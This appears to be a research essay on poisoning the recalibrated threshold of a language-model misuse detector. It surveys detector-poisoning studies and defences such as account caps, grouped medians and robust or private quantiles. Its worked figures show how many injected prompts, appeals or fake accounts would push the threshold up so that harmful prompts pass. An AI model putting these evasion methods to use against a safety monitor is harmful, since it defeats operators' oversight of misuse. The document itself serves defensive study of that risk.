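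The cap on false positives doesn't carry over. In the original setting, the accepted region is a ball, so moving it towards a target leaves ordinary points outside on the opposite side, and the resulting false alarms reveal the attack. A misuse detector has nothing to flag on the low side. Raising T only reduces false positives, and an operator who waited for them to increase would wait in vain. (The same asymmetry makes the assumption that the detector accepts every benign point more accurate as T rises.)

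The attack is also easier when the detector uses one score instead of many dimensions. Kloft and Laskov had to build requests that matched a desired combination of thousands of byte sequences, and with real requests they could do so only approximately. With one score, the attacker can use any prompt that scores just under T.

### Gradual poisoning of network monitors

A "boiling frog" attack, named after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating, keeps each step small enough for the detector to accept. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested it in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, using traffic records from Abilene, a research network that linked 12 sites across the United States.

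The detector they attacked was built to detect denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. It used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. From one week's measurements, it learned four directions that captured most of the normal variation across 54 network links. The next week, it scored each measurement by how much those directions left unexplained.

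The simulated attacker controlled one site and, in the week before a planned flood, sent junk traffic, or chaff, along the route the flood would take. The chaff made traffic on that route vary more, so the detector learned to treat variation there as normal. Without chaff, the detector missed 4% of floods. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. The most effective chaff was heaviest when real traffic was already heavy.

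In the boiling-frog version, the attacker began with little chaff and increased it each week, while the detector retrained weekly and rejected chaff that looked anomalous. A 5% weekly increase in volume gave the attacker a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors* concludes that spreading out the poisoning greatly reduces the volume of chaff and only moderately lengthens the attack. Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two fastest rates raised the miss rate significantly within a few weeks. The slower ones took many weeks to do so but were harder to notice.

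#### The ANTIDOTE defence

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) proposes a defence, ANTIDOTE, that replaces PCA with PCA-Grid, a variant less influenced by extreme values. Nelson compared the PCA and ANTIDOTE detectors on all 144 routes through the network. They performed similarly on clean data. With 10% chaff, the trade-off between detection and false positives became much worse for the PCA detector but only slightly worse for ANTIDOTE.

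Changing the method also required a new threshold. The original detector's cutoff formula worked well for PCA's scores but would have flagged far too much normal traffic if applied to PCA-Grid's. ANTIDOTE instead sets its cutoff from a fitted Laplace distribution.

The chaff lowered the flood's own score, but an attacker who moves only T can't lower the score of a harmful prompt. The timing does carry over, because a detector that takes each week's small change as the starting point for the next can end up far from where it began, even if no single change is large.

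### Poisoning detectors in industrial plants

An industrial control system uses sensor readings to run a physical process, such as water treatment. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) studied detectors that retrain on readings from normal operation, excluding any that raised an alert. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings. It raised an alert when the reproduction error stayed above a fixed threshold for several readings in a row.

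The simulated attacker knew everything about the detector and could falsify one sensor. The attacker's goal was to make the detector accept a planned false reading, such as a low water level in a full tank, which would cause the plant to keep filling the tank until it overflowed. One method moved the falsified readings towards the planned ones in the largest steps that raised no alert, and the detector retrained on the result after each step. The researchers recreated seven attacks using recordings from a small-scale treatment plant in Singapore.

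When the detector analyzed readings in sequences of two, this method succeeded for all seven attacks. It needed between 1 and 11 poisoned samples, each a long stretch of readings. With sequences of 30, it succeeded for six attacks and needed between 5 and 39 samples. A more elaborate method, which calculated how each sample would change the network, succeeded for six attacks with sequences of two and four with sequences of 30. Excluding flagged data therefore forced the attacker to work gradually but usually did not stop the attack.

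Lowering the threshold was an effective defence. At a threshold of 0.2, two of the attacks needed only one or two poisoned samples, whatever the sequence length. At 0.1, one of those attacks failed when the sequence length was ten or more. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on this plant's data, so the original setting gave the attacker much more room than necessary. This room corresponds to the margin δ, because it limits how far each poisoned sample can go before the detector rejects it.

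Kravchik and colleagues also ran two detectors side by side and rejected data if either raised an alert. On artificial signals, an attack took eight samples against a detector that used short sequences, five against one that used long sequences, and 62 against both together. This suggests adding a prompt's score to a misuse detector's window only if the prompt passes two different detectors. The benefit would depend on how differently the two score the attacker's prompts, and the experiment tested only one pair of sequence lengths.

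These results probably overstate what an outsider could do to a plant. The attacker in the experiments could simulate every retraining in advance, and the researchers did not test a live system. On the artificial signals, the poisoning often required several times as much data as the original training set.

### When past decisions return as labels

A detector that recalibrates on passed traffic treats its own earlier decisions as labels, because whatever it passed counts as benign. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (Dmitriev, Franck and colleagues, 2025) analyzes learning under such conditions. In each round, a learner announces a rule for labelling items and then sees one item with a label. The label may be true, or an adversary may replay the label that one of the learner's earlier rules gave that item. The learner can't tell which, and only its errors on true labels count as mistakes.

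In the simplest case, items have scores from 1 to N, and everything at or above some unknown threshold is harmful. If the learner sees only true labels, it can halve the range of possible thresholds with each mistake, so it makes about log₂ N mistakes, or ten for 1,000 scores. With replays, an adversary can force any method to make a number of mistakes proportional to N, given enough rounds.

Halving fails because it moves the threshold in both directions. Suppose the learner first tries 500, learns from a true label that 500 is benign, and then tries 750. A score of 600 is harmful under the first threshold and benign under the second. The adversary can replay either label, so no label the learner later sees for 600 proves which is true. If the true label of 600 is still in doubt, the adversary can cause mistakes indefinitely by returning to it.

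The best strategy, up to a constant factor, only ever lowers the threshold. The learner starts with a threshold above every score and lowers it to the score of any item labelled harmful that the current rule would pass. All its earlier rules flagged less than the current one, so none of them can have flagged that item, and the label must be true. However, each mistake may lower the threshold by only a single step. If the items arrive at random from a fixed distribution, the expected number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

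The single score is a favourable case here. Dmitriev and colleagues also analyzed a learner that must find a convex region, one without dents or holes, from randomly drawn items. In one dimension the number of mistakes again grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, R. In d dimensions, for d of two or more, it grows as

$$R^{(d-1)/(d+1)}$$

Ignoring constant factors, a million rounds would produce about 14 mistakes in one dimension, 100 in two and 1,000 in three.

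Misuse detectors don't meet the conditions for these bounds because the analysis assumes that a fixed threshold perfectly separates harmful from benign items, whereas real scores overlap and shift when the model changes. A threshold that only falls also couldn't follow an update that raised everyone's scores, and one that starts by flagging everything and only rises couldn't follow an update that lowered them.

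A detector that recalibrates on passed traffic is worse off than the learner in this theory, because it receives no true labels. If the adversary only replays old labels, the learner makes no counted mistakes and learns nothing about the true threshold. Likewise, a window of passed prompts is consistent with a detector threshold that is correct, too high or too low. To tell which, the operator needs some judgments that did not come from the detector.

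## Corrections from user reports and automatically generated examples

Users and language models can provide judgments from outside the detector. Users may appeal when their prompts are flagged, or click a thumbs-up when they like an answer. A second language model can act as an automatic judge that labels prompts as benign or harmful. A model can also write synthetic examples, which are new prompts with labels chosen in advance. These sources cost less than expert reviewers, but outsiders can influence most of them.

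An operator can use the labels to reset T without changing any scores, for instance by setting it at the 99th percentile of scores for prompts labeled benign. The operator can also retrain the detector on the labels, which changes the scores. A threshold that is too high lets through every prompt that scores below it, whereas a badly retrained detector may start to miss one kind of harmful prompt and still catch the rest.

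### How labels move the threshold

Suppose a service handles 100,000 prompts a day and the operator estimates the false-positive rate by counting successful appeals. In the worked case, with benign scores around 0 and harmful scores around 3, a 1% false-positive rate means about 1,000 wrongly flagged prompts a day. If one in 20 of these leads to a successful appeal, the operator sees about 50 successful appeals a day and resets T to keep the count at that level.

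An attacker who wins 25 appeals a day, on prompts that score above T, leaves room for only 25 from everyone else. T then rises until the false-positive rate is 0.5%, and the detection rate falls from 75% to 66%. If the attacker wins 45 appeals a day, the detection rate falls to 46%. Under the quantile rule, the same drops in detection took about 500 and 900 injected prompts. Each appeal has 20 times the effect of an injected prompt because most wrongly flagged users never appeal.

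The attacker's appeals can be truthful. If the injected prompts are harmless but score high, a careful reviewer should uphold every appeal. The labels are then correct, but the people who appealed are not a representative sample of those the detector flagged.

An automatic judge can avoid this problem if the operator gives it a random sample of traffic, because the attacker's share of the sample is then about the same as in the window. The attacker then needs as many prompts as before. Harmless injected prompts with high scores stay in the sample, since the judge correctly labels them benign. A judge is most useful against an ordinary rise in misuse. When 5% of traffic is harmful, setting T at the 99th percentile of unlabeled traffic gives a T of 3.85 and a detection rate of 20%. If a judge first removes nine in ten of the harmful prompts, T is 2.49 and the detection rate is about 70%. This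 assumes that the judge errs equally often at every score, but it probably errs more on prompts written to look harmless.

Thumbs-up ratings are poor evidence that an exchange was benign. A user who got help with a cyberattack has as much reason to give one as any other user, so a rule that labels well-rated exchanges as benign will also label successful misuse as benign.

Synthetic examples are harder for outsiders to influence if the generating model works only from the operator's instructions. But these examples may resemble real traffic no better than the curated Dolly prompts did, and thresholds set on the Dolly prompts flagged far too many real users. If the model instead imitates recent traffic, attackers can influence what it imitates.

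### False votes in webmail

Webmail providers have the longest experience with this kind of feedback. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen (2007), in *The War Against Spam*, describe how Gmail combined automatic classification with users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" to compute a reputation for each sender. Messages from senders with very low reputations went straight to the spam folder. The system that learned new filtering rules also relied heavily on the clicks.

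Missing user reports caused labeling errors even without an attacker. Users report only the filter's mistakes, and many never report any. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, and the system treats unreported messages in the inbox as legitimate, most copies of that spam enter the training data with the wrong label. Taylor and colleagues found that the shortage of reports was worse for legitimate mail wrongly filtered as spam, because many users rarely open their spam folder.

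In a sample of data from a large email provider, users filed about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports (Zheleva, Kołcz and Getoor, 2009, *Trusting Spam Reporters*). An attacker could therefore supply 1% of the "not spam" reports by filing only about 300 a day.

For a misuse detector, the imbalance is probably reversed. A person who receives spam has a reason to report it, but the only user who sees that a harmful prompt got through is usually the one who sent it. Nearly all voluntary corrections will then concern prompts that the detector flagged, and acting on them raises T. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* studies learning when labels arrive for only one of a classifier's two decisions, and warns that this can severely impair some standard learning methods.

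Spammers have exploited "not spam" votes on a large scale. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers had taken over users' accounts and used bots to vote "not spam" on their own incoming spam, so that the addresses it came from could keep sending for longer. The researchers looked for groups of accounts that behaved alike and found 1.1 million potentially compromised ones, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. Limiting votes per account does little against someone who controls a million accounts.

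Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, described the same tactic first-hand on his personal blog. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), he reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not give report volumes or say how far any attempt succeeded, so his account shows that attackers try this but not how well it works against a large provider.

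His countermeasures are general advice, not a description of how Google handled those four attempts. He recommends limiting how much of the training data a small group of users or IP addresses can supply, or giving less weight to each additional report from the same user. He also recommends running a retrained classifier beside the old one on the same traffic before launch, and testing it on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content.

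Old and new thresholds are especially easy to compare, because only prompts that score between the two values of T get a different decision. In the worked case, suppose 0.4% of 100,000 prompts are harmful and a reset raises T from 2.33 to 3.09. About 1,000 prompts score between the two values, and roughly 110 of those are harmful. Someone who read a random 50 of the 1,000 would expect to find five or six harmful prompts.

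#### Weighting reporters by their record

Zheleva and colleagues tested a system that gives each reporter a trust score between 0 and 1. Reporters gain trust by being among the first to report spam that trusted users later confirm, and lose it by marking confirmed spam as "not spam". In the strictest setting, each reward raises the score by a tenth of its remaining distance to 1, with at most one reward a day, and each false "not spam" report removes 90% of the reporter's trust. A newcomer needs at least 22 days to reach the trusted level of 0.9, and a single false report then cuts that score to 0.09.

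In a simulation of 1,000 users, 15% were malicious and filed truthful reports only 30% of the time. The strictest setting kept all malicious users out of the trusted group, but it also excluded 22% of honest users. When trust was easy to gain and slow to lose, all honest users got in, but malicious users made up 14% of the trusted group. Malicious users who almost always reported truthfully could get in even under the strictest setting, although they made up less than a fifth of the group.

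The system weighs only reports that something is spam. Zheleva and colleagues wanted an equivalent for "not spam" reports but considered it harder to build, because ordinary users file so few. Appeals are similar to "not spam" reports, so an operator who resets T from them would need that equivalent. The method also depends on many people receiving nearly the same message, so that one person's report can confirm another's. Chat model users mostly write their own prompts, so other users can't confirm or dispute their reports.

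### Poisoning a spam filter with correct labels

The webmail attackers supplied false labels, but Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that correctly labeled mail can also do serious damage. They attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter that learns from mail labeled as spam or legitimate. They assumed that an organization retrains the filter periodically, for example every week, on all the mail its users receive. The simulated attacker could send mail with any text in the body, and all of it entered the training data correctly labeled as spam.

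SpamBayes gives every word a score based on how often it appears in each kind of mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{s}{s + h}$$

Here s is the share of spam messages that contain the word w, and h is the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter moves the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, then combines the scores of up to 150 of a message's most informative words into one score between 0 and 1. By default, it treats a message as legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between.

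The attacker wanted legitimate mail to end up in the spam folder so that the victim would switch the filter off. The attack messages contained tens of thousands of ordinary words. Suppose the training set holds 5,000 messages of each kind, and a fairly rare word appears in 20 legitimate messages and two spam messages, which gives it a spam score of 0.09. Adding 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.83. A common word that appears in 500 legitimate messages and 50 spam messages also starts at 0.09, but rises only to 0.23.

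Adding 101 attack messages to a training set of 10,000, about 1% of the total, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because each message was very long. At 2%, the attack messages contained 6.4 times as many words and other tokens as all the original mail. An operator who measured contributions by length would have noticed the attack immediately.

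The researchers also tested a focused attack, which aims to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the targets. An attacker who can only move T could not target a single message this way.

#### Rejecting messages that do harm

Their first defense, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each candidate message before the filter learns from it. The operator trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the candidate, and compares their errors on 50 further messages. The operator runs five such trials with different random samples and discards the candidate if it made the results much worse.

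In a small test, the defense caught every message from the broad attack and rejected no ordinary spam. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, compared with at most 4.4 for ordinary spam. The defense could not identify focused attack messages, because they affected the classification of a message that had not yet arrived.

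This test would not work for a quantile threshold. In a window of 100,000 prompts, one injected prompt that scores above T raises T by about 0.0004, exactly as much as a genuine prompt would. An operator would have to test prompts in groups, such as everything from one account or one network, and an attacker could respond by spreading the prompts over more accounts.

#### Moving the thresholds as a defense

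The other defense was an adaptive threshold. Poisoned training raised the scores of legitimate mail, but it tended to raise the scores of spam too. If both rise by the same amount, the filter still ranks messages as well as before, and raising the thresholds restores its accuracy.

To find those thresholds, the researchers trained the filter on half of the labeled mail and scored the other half. For any candidate threshold t, they computed

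$$g(t) = \frac{\text{spam scoring below } t}{\text{spam scoring below } t + \text{legitimate mail scoring above } t}$$

One version set the lower threshold where g is 0.05 and the upper threshold where g is 0.95. The other used 0.10 and 0.90, which narrows the "unsure" range.

With these thresholds, the filter never classified legitimate mail as spam at any level of attack, and it marked only a moderate amount as unsure. But it also marked almost all spam as unsure, even when the attack made up only 1% of the mail, so users would have had to sort that spam themselves. This can happen because the rule sets the upper threshold where spam scoring below it outnumbers legitimate mail scoring above it by 19 to 1, which fixes the ratio between the two kinds of error but not their number.

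The scores had probably not all shifted by the same amount. Spam that already scored close to 1 could hardly score higher, while scores for legitimate mail could rise into the same range, and no threshold can separate messages whose scores overlap.

Adapting the threshold helped defend SpamBayes because the attacker had changed the scores. When the attacker injects prompts to move T and the detector stays the same, adapting the threshold causes the damage. The SpamBayes rule also used labels, which showed where legitimate mail scored after the attack. An attacker who could add high-scoring mail labeled legitimate could have manipulated the thresholds themselves. Nelson and colleagues excluded such mail from their experiments but noted that it could enable stronger attacks, including ones that put spam in the inbox. An attacker can add such mail by casting false "not spam" votes.

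Honest labeling mistakes can also do harm. Sculley and Cormack found that inaccurate feedback could damage or even break leading spam filters, including recent winners of a public competition. They could make the filters withstand random errors, but real users' errors remained difficult. An operator who tests a recalibration rule by flipping labels at random may therefore overestimate how well it will handle real users' feedback.

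### Safeguards that retrain after deployment

Some proposed safeguards for language models retrain the detector on new attacks as they arrive. Yang, Fu and colleagues propose one in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) because fixed detectors can miss new attacks. LlamaGuard, an openly available safety classifier, caught 72% of harmful prompts in plain language but only 12% after one jailbreak method rewrote them.

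AdaptiveGuard is a small language model with 137 million parameters that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It also measures how unfamiliar each prompt is. For a prompt x, it takes a list of numbers f(x) from its second-to-last layer and computes

$$d(x) = \min_{c}\sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average of that list over the safe or the unsafe training prompts, and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. A prompt far from both averages counts as unfamiliar and triggers a small update to the model's weights. The cutoff for unfamiliarity is the 99th percentile of the distances in the original training data, so live traffic cannot move it.

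Yang and colleagues tested the system on ten jailbreak methods. The unfamiliarity measure caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it picked out were jailbreaks. They then updated the model on one prompt at a time and tested it on 50 others made with the same method. The model typically reached its best detection rate after two updates, though the hardest method took 38. On ordinary prompts, its F1 score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its initial value of about 85%.

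Every prompt used for these updates was a jailbreak, which would not be true of live traffic. More than half the prompts in the detection test were jailbreaks, and the reported figures imply that about 3.5% of the rest also counted as unfamiliar. If that rate held on a service where 0.4% of prompts were jailbreaks, about nine in ten updates would come from prompts that were not jailbreaks. Training on them as harmful would teach the detector to flag unusual but harmless prompts. Labeling them with the detector's own classifications would bring back the problem of learning from past decisions.

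An attacker could add to these errors by sending unfamiliar but harmless prompts. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but a detector that can learn a new attack from two prompts might also learn something false from very few. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning about 1% of a jailbreak classifier's training data can severely distort the classifier. A language model generates part of that training data.

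Retraining also makes the old threshold unreliable, as replacing the underlying model did in Shire and Kim's tests. An operator who retrains on user reports and then resets T from unlabeled traffic lets outsiders influence both the scores and T. A manipulated T is easier to fix than a poisoned detector, because the operator can correct it with one calculation if the scores are clean. To repair a poisoned detector, the operator must go back to a copy saved before the attack, or find the bad examples and retrain without them.

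## Limits on how far traffic can move the threshold

An operator can keep resetting the threshold T from unlabeled traffic while limiting how much any one source can change it. Some limits restrict what each account contributes to the calculation, and others restrict how fast or how far T may move. None of them requires labels, but each causes more false alarms, adds noise or slows the detector's reaction to legitimate changes in traffic.

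### Counting each account once

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests from 100,000 honest accounts and sets T at the 99th percentile of the scores. About 10,100 injected requests would make up 1% of the window, enough to break the rule, and one account could send them all. If the operator instead draws one request at random from each account and uses only those scores, the attacker needs 1% of the accounts, or about 1,010. With H honest accounts and a target rate α, the number is

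$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,H$$

A looser cap helps the attacker, because the attacker will use the full allowance and most honest users won't. If the cap is ten requests and honest accounts supply four scores each on average, 404 attacker accounts are enough.

Fake accounts are cheap in many countries. Many platforms verify new accounts by text message, and an attacker can buy these verifications. Their average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan, according to a University of Cambridge price index described in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025). At those prices, 1,010 verifications would cost about $263, $101 or $4,980. The index covers more than 500 platforms, so the price for any one service may differ. A service that requires payment or an identity document would also cost the attacker more.

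Attackers have already run far more accounts than this on a language-model service. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its model's abilities. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the company as saying that a single network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced each banned account with a new one. These accounts were not used to move a threshold, but they show how many a well-funded group can obtain.

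How well the cap works therefore depends on the size of the service. If a service has 100,000 honest accounts, 20,000 fake ones make up 17% of the total, which is easily enough to defeat a 1% rule, but if it has 10 million, they make up only 0.2%. In the worked case, with benign scores around 0 and harmful scores around 3, a 0.2% share raises T only from 2.33 to 2.41.

#### The cost to heavy users

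The cap also changes what the target rate means. T now flags 1% of requests from a typical account, which may not be 1% of all requests. Imagine that 1% of the accounts belong to software companies that send half the traffic, and that their benign requests score one point higher than everyone else's:

| How the operator sets T | T | Flagged, heavy users | Flagged, other users | Flagged, all benign requests |
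|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request counts | 3.07 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Every account counts once | 2.36 | 8.7% | 0.9% | 4.8% |

If the companies' scores later drift upward, T will barely move, because the companies supply only 1% of the scores. A change that shifts everyone's scores, such as a model update, still moves T by the full amount of the shift.

Researchers in private data analysis face the same choice. *Click Without Compromise* (2024), a paper on ad measurement, explains that a small cap on each user's records discards many records and biases the result, while a large cap requires more noise to protect privacy. Its method resets the cap daily to a quantile of records per user. If a misuse detector did this, an attacker with many busy accounts could influence the cap as well as T, so a fixed cap is safer.

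### Taking the median of several thresholds

Another method counts all of an account's requests but confines them to one part of the calculation. The operator randomly assigns accounts to 101 groups, computes the 99th percentile of each group's scores, and sets T to the median of the 101 results. An account that sends a million requests can distort its own group's result, but the median will still fall between the two middle values of the other 100.

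With 1,000,000 honest requests, each group has about 9,900, so an attacker can capture one with about 100 high-scoring requests. Controlling the median requires capturing 51 groups. If accounts are assigned to groups randomly and secretly, some of the attacker's accounts will land in groups the attacker has already captured, so reaching 51 different groups takes about 71 accounts on average. Capturing fewer than 51 has little effect on the median. In the worked case, thresholds from clean groups vary with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so an attacker who holds 50 groups can raise the median only to about 2.41, while one who holds 51 can move T to wherever their own scores are.

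An attacker needs fewer accounts against this method than against the cap of one request, 71 instead of 1,010, but the method treats heavy users more fairly. The 1,000 companies in the example above would spread over all the groups, about ten in each, and their traffic would count in full. But a single very large customer would affect only one group, so a change in that customer's traffic would not move T.

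Using both methods doesn't give the sum of their protections. If each account counts once and an attacker has 505 accounts, about five land in each group. Every group's threshold, and so the median, then rises to about 2.57. An attacker who can choose which groups to join does better than against a single pooled quantile, because ten accounts in each of 51 groups, 510 in all, are enough. Group assignment must therefore depend on something the attacker can't choose or predict.

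*Continual Mean Estimation Under User-Level Privacy* (2022) limits how many groups a user can reach in a different way. Its algorithm places each user's samples next to one another and caps their number at the size of one group, so they fall into at most two groups. It then takes a randomized median of the groups' averages.

T also needn't be the median of the 101 group thresholds. If T is the 26th lowest instead, an attacker must capture 76 groups to raise it at will, which takes about 140 accounts on average. In the worked case, switching from the median lowers T by about 0.03 and raises the false-positive rate from 1% to about 1.07%.

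### Calibration that tolerates a stated number of bad points

Some conformal prediction methods come with a proof that up to a certain number of poisoned points can't change a result. These methods list every class whose score reaches a threshold, which is set using labeled examples so that the list contains the true class at a target rate.

Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, divide the calibration examples into groups, compute a threshold from each, and let the groups vote on every class. An attacker may insert, delete or relabel points, but each poisoned point affects only one group, so the proof consists of counting votes. If a class's surplus over the votes it needs exceeds the number of poisoned points, the attacker can't remove it from the prediction set.

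The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 calibration images in 22 groups and a 90% target. Without poisoning, the lists contained the true class 90.2% of the time. With four poisoned points, the researchers could prove for over 93% of test images that no class would disappear from the list. With 15, they could prove for over 87% that no class would be added. The guarantee against removal tolerates fewer poisoned points because their formula requires a class to get 18 of the 22 votes, so losing five votes can remove even a class that every group supports.

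For a single score, taking the median of the thresholds amounts to the same kind of vote with a simple majority, because a prompt scores above the median exactly when more than half the groups would flag it. The proof treats a group as lost after one poisoned point. This is cautious for a group of 45 images, and far more so for one with 9,900 requests. The groups also can't be too small. With k groups, the calibration set needs at least

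$$k\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)$$

points. For 101 groups, that comes to about 10,000 scores at a 1% target and 101,000 at 0.1%.

#### Assuming the worst about the window

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, assume that an attacker has altered up to k points in a single calibration set. They consider every clean set that could have produced the altered one and use the most cautious threshold any of them gives. On CIFAR-10, with between 100 and 150 calibration points and a 90% target, adversarial changes to two labels reduced coverage under the ordinary threshold from 89.7% to 85.9%. The cautious threshold restored it to 90.1%, but on clean data it increased the average prediction set from 1.41 classes to 1.62.

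Scholten and Günnemann point out that this guarantee covers altered points but not inserted or deleted ones, and an attacker who sends prompts inserts them. For a quantile of one score, the same reasoning extends easily to insertion. Suppose the operator wants to tolerate an injected share of up to ε. In the worst case, all the injected prompts have the highest scores in the window. The operator therefore sets T so that the detector flags not a share α of the window but

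$$\varepsilon + \alpha(1-\varepsilon)$$

If an attacker supplies a share ε above T, the detector still flags a share α of everyone else's requests. With a target α of 1% and an allowance ε of 0.5%, T is 2.17 when there is no attack, which gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a detection rate of 80%. An attack that uses the whole allowance raises T to 2.33, its intended value. The allowance raises the breakdown point from 1% to about 1.5%.

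The allowance doesn't slow the response to any legitimate change in traffic, and it absorbs a small rise in ordinary misuse. However, it causes 50% more false alarms on every day without an attack. With a cap of one request per account, the 0.5% corresponds to about 500 accounts in the example.

More recent work on robust conformal prediction often concerns a different attack, evasion, in which the attacker alters test inputs. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) shows that calibrating on deliberately altered examples can compensate for these changes. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), work by Zargarbashi and colleagues covers both altered inputs and poisoning. No published certificate appears to cover a misuse threshold that recalibrates on unlabeled traffic.

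### Random samples and attackers who react

The threshold depends on chance when it is computed from one randomly drawn request per account, or from a random sample of traffic kept to save storage. Standard sampling theory assumes that nobody chooses new data in response to what was drawn.

*The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) drops that assumption. Its simulated attacker sees whether the sampler kept each item before choosing the next. Suppose the items are numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker first sends 0.5, then sends the midpoint of the upper half of the range if the sampler kept 0.5, or of the lower half if it didn't. The attacker keeps halving the remaining range in this way, so each new number is larger than every kept one and smaller than every discarded one. If the sampler keeps each item with a fixed probability, its sample ends up containing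 exactly the smallest numbers in the stream. The reverse strategy fills the sample with the largest numbers, which would raise T in a misuse detector.

The attack needs numbers of extraordinary precision because the range halves every time. If a detector has 10,000 possible scores, the attacker runs out of distinct values after about 13 requests. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev proved that a large enough sample resists every strategy. For a reservoir, a sample of fixed size in which new items replace random old ones, the share of items below any given score is within h of its share in the whole stream, with probability at least 1 − γ, if the reservoir holds at least

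$$\frac{2\left(\ln |U| + \ln(2/\gamma)\right)}{h^2}$$

items, where |U| is the number of possible scores. A somewhat larger reservoir keeps the sample representative throughout the stream, which an operator who resets T repeatedly would need.

At ordinary sample sizes, this guarantee is too weak for thresholds far out in the tail. With 10,000 possible scores and a 1% chance of failure, a reservoir of 100,000 allows an error of up to 1.7 percentage points, which is more than the 1% target itself. Limiting the error to 0.1 points would require a reservoir of 29 million. The bound covers the worst possible attacker, so typical errors should be much smaller.

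A simpler solution is to leave out the randomness. As Ben-Eliezer and Yogev note, a deterministic method that works on fixed data also works against an attacker who reacts. For a single score, the operator can keep a counter for each of the 10,000 possible values and compute the exact quantile of all traffic.

A quantile computed from a robust sample matches that of the whole stream, including the attacker's requests, so an attacker who sends 1% of the traffic can still defeat a rule that flags 1% of requests. Robust sampling keeps the attacker from gaining extra influence by knowing which requests were drawn, and it tracks any drift that the full quantile would.

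Woodruff and Zhou (2026) stress in their survey, *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, that the problem can arise without an attacker, whenever an algorithm's outputs influence its later inputs. They also describe a way to use differential privacy to hide random choices from an adversary. Some randomness is useful for account caps and grouped medians, and drawing new random values at each reset limits what an attacker can learn from earlier ones.

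### Private quantiles

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. The algorithm adds randomness so that replacing one person's data changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\lambda}$, where a smaller λ means stronger protection. (The literature calls this parameter ε, which here denotes the injected share.)

Gillenwater, Joseph and Kulesza (2021), in *Differentially Private Quantiles*, give a method for computing one or more quantiles this way. For a single threshold, it draws T at random from a fixed range, with a probability density proportional to

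$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\big|r(t)-\alpha n\big|\right)$$

where n is the number of scores and r(t) is the number above t. Values of t that flag close to the right number are the most likely. The method moves any score outside the range to its nearest end. It also assumes that each person contributes at most one value. *Algorithms for bounding contribution for histogram estimation under user-level privacy* (2022) warns that methods built on this assumption can't protect users who contribute many. A misuse detector would therefore need the account cap first.

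The protection weakens quickly when accounts work together. If one account can change a probability by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$, m accounts can change it by $e^{m\lambda}$. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, proved a corresponding result for poisoned training data. They measured how far the trained model is from the attacker's goal and showed that dividing this measure by τ requires changing at least $\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\tau$ items. In experiments, their attacks worked once they could change enough items, though private training resisted better than the theory required.

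In the worked case, the privacy guarantee adds little to a cap. The case has 100,000 accounts that count once each, λ = 0.1 and a range that ends at 10. Without an attack, the chance that T exceeds 3 is less than one in $10^{18}$. The guarantee implies that an attacker needs at least about 410 accounts to raise this chance to one half. Moving the ordinary quantile to 3, without added noise, takes about 870 accounts, and moving the private version there takes about the same number.

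A smaller λ covers larger groups of accounts but makes T unreliable. With λ = 0.01, T would exceed 3 about 23% of the time even without an attacker, because the noise can easily outweigh the 1,000 scores that determine the 99th percentile. Private quantiles do make it harder for attackers to tell whether a few test injections had an effect. They also follow drift in honest traffic as ordinary quantiles do, but only within the fixed range.

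Newer methods also aim for privacy. *Differentially Private Conformal Prediction via Quantile Binary Search* (Romanus and Molinari, 2025) searches for the quantile in private steps and reports that coverage can fall slightly below its target when the calibration set is finite. A detector calibrated on benign prompts would then produce slightly more false positives than intended.

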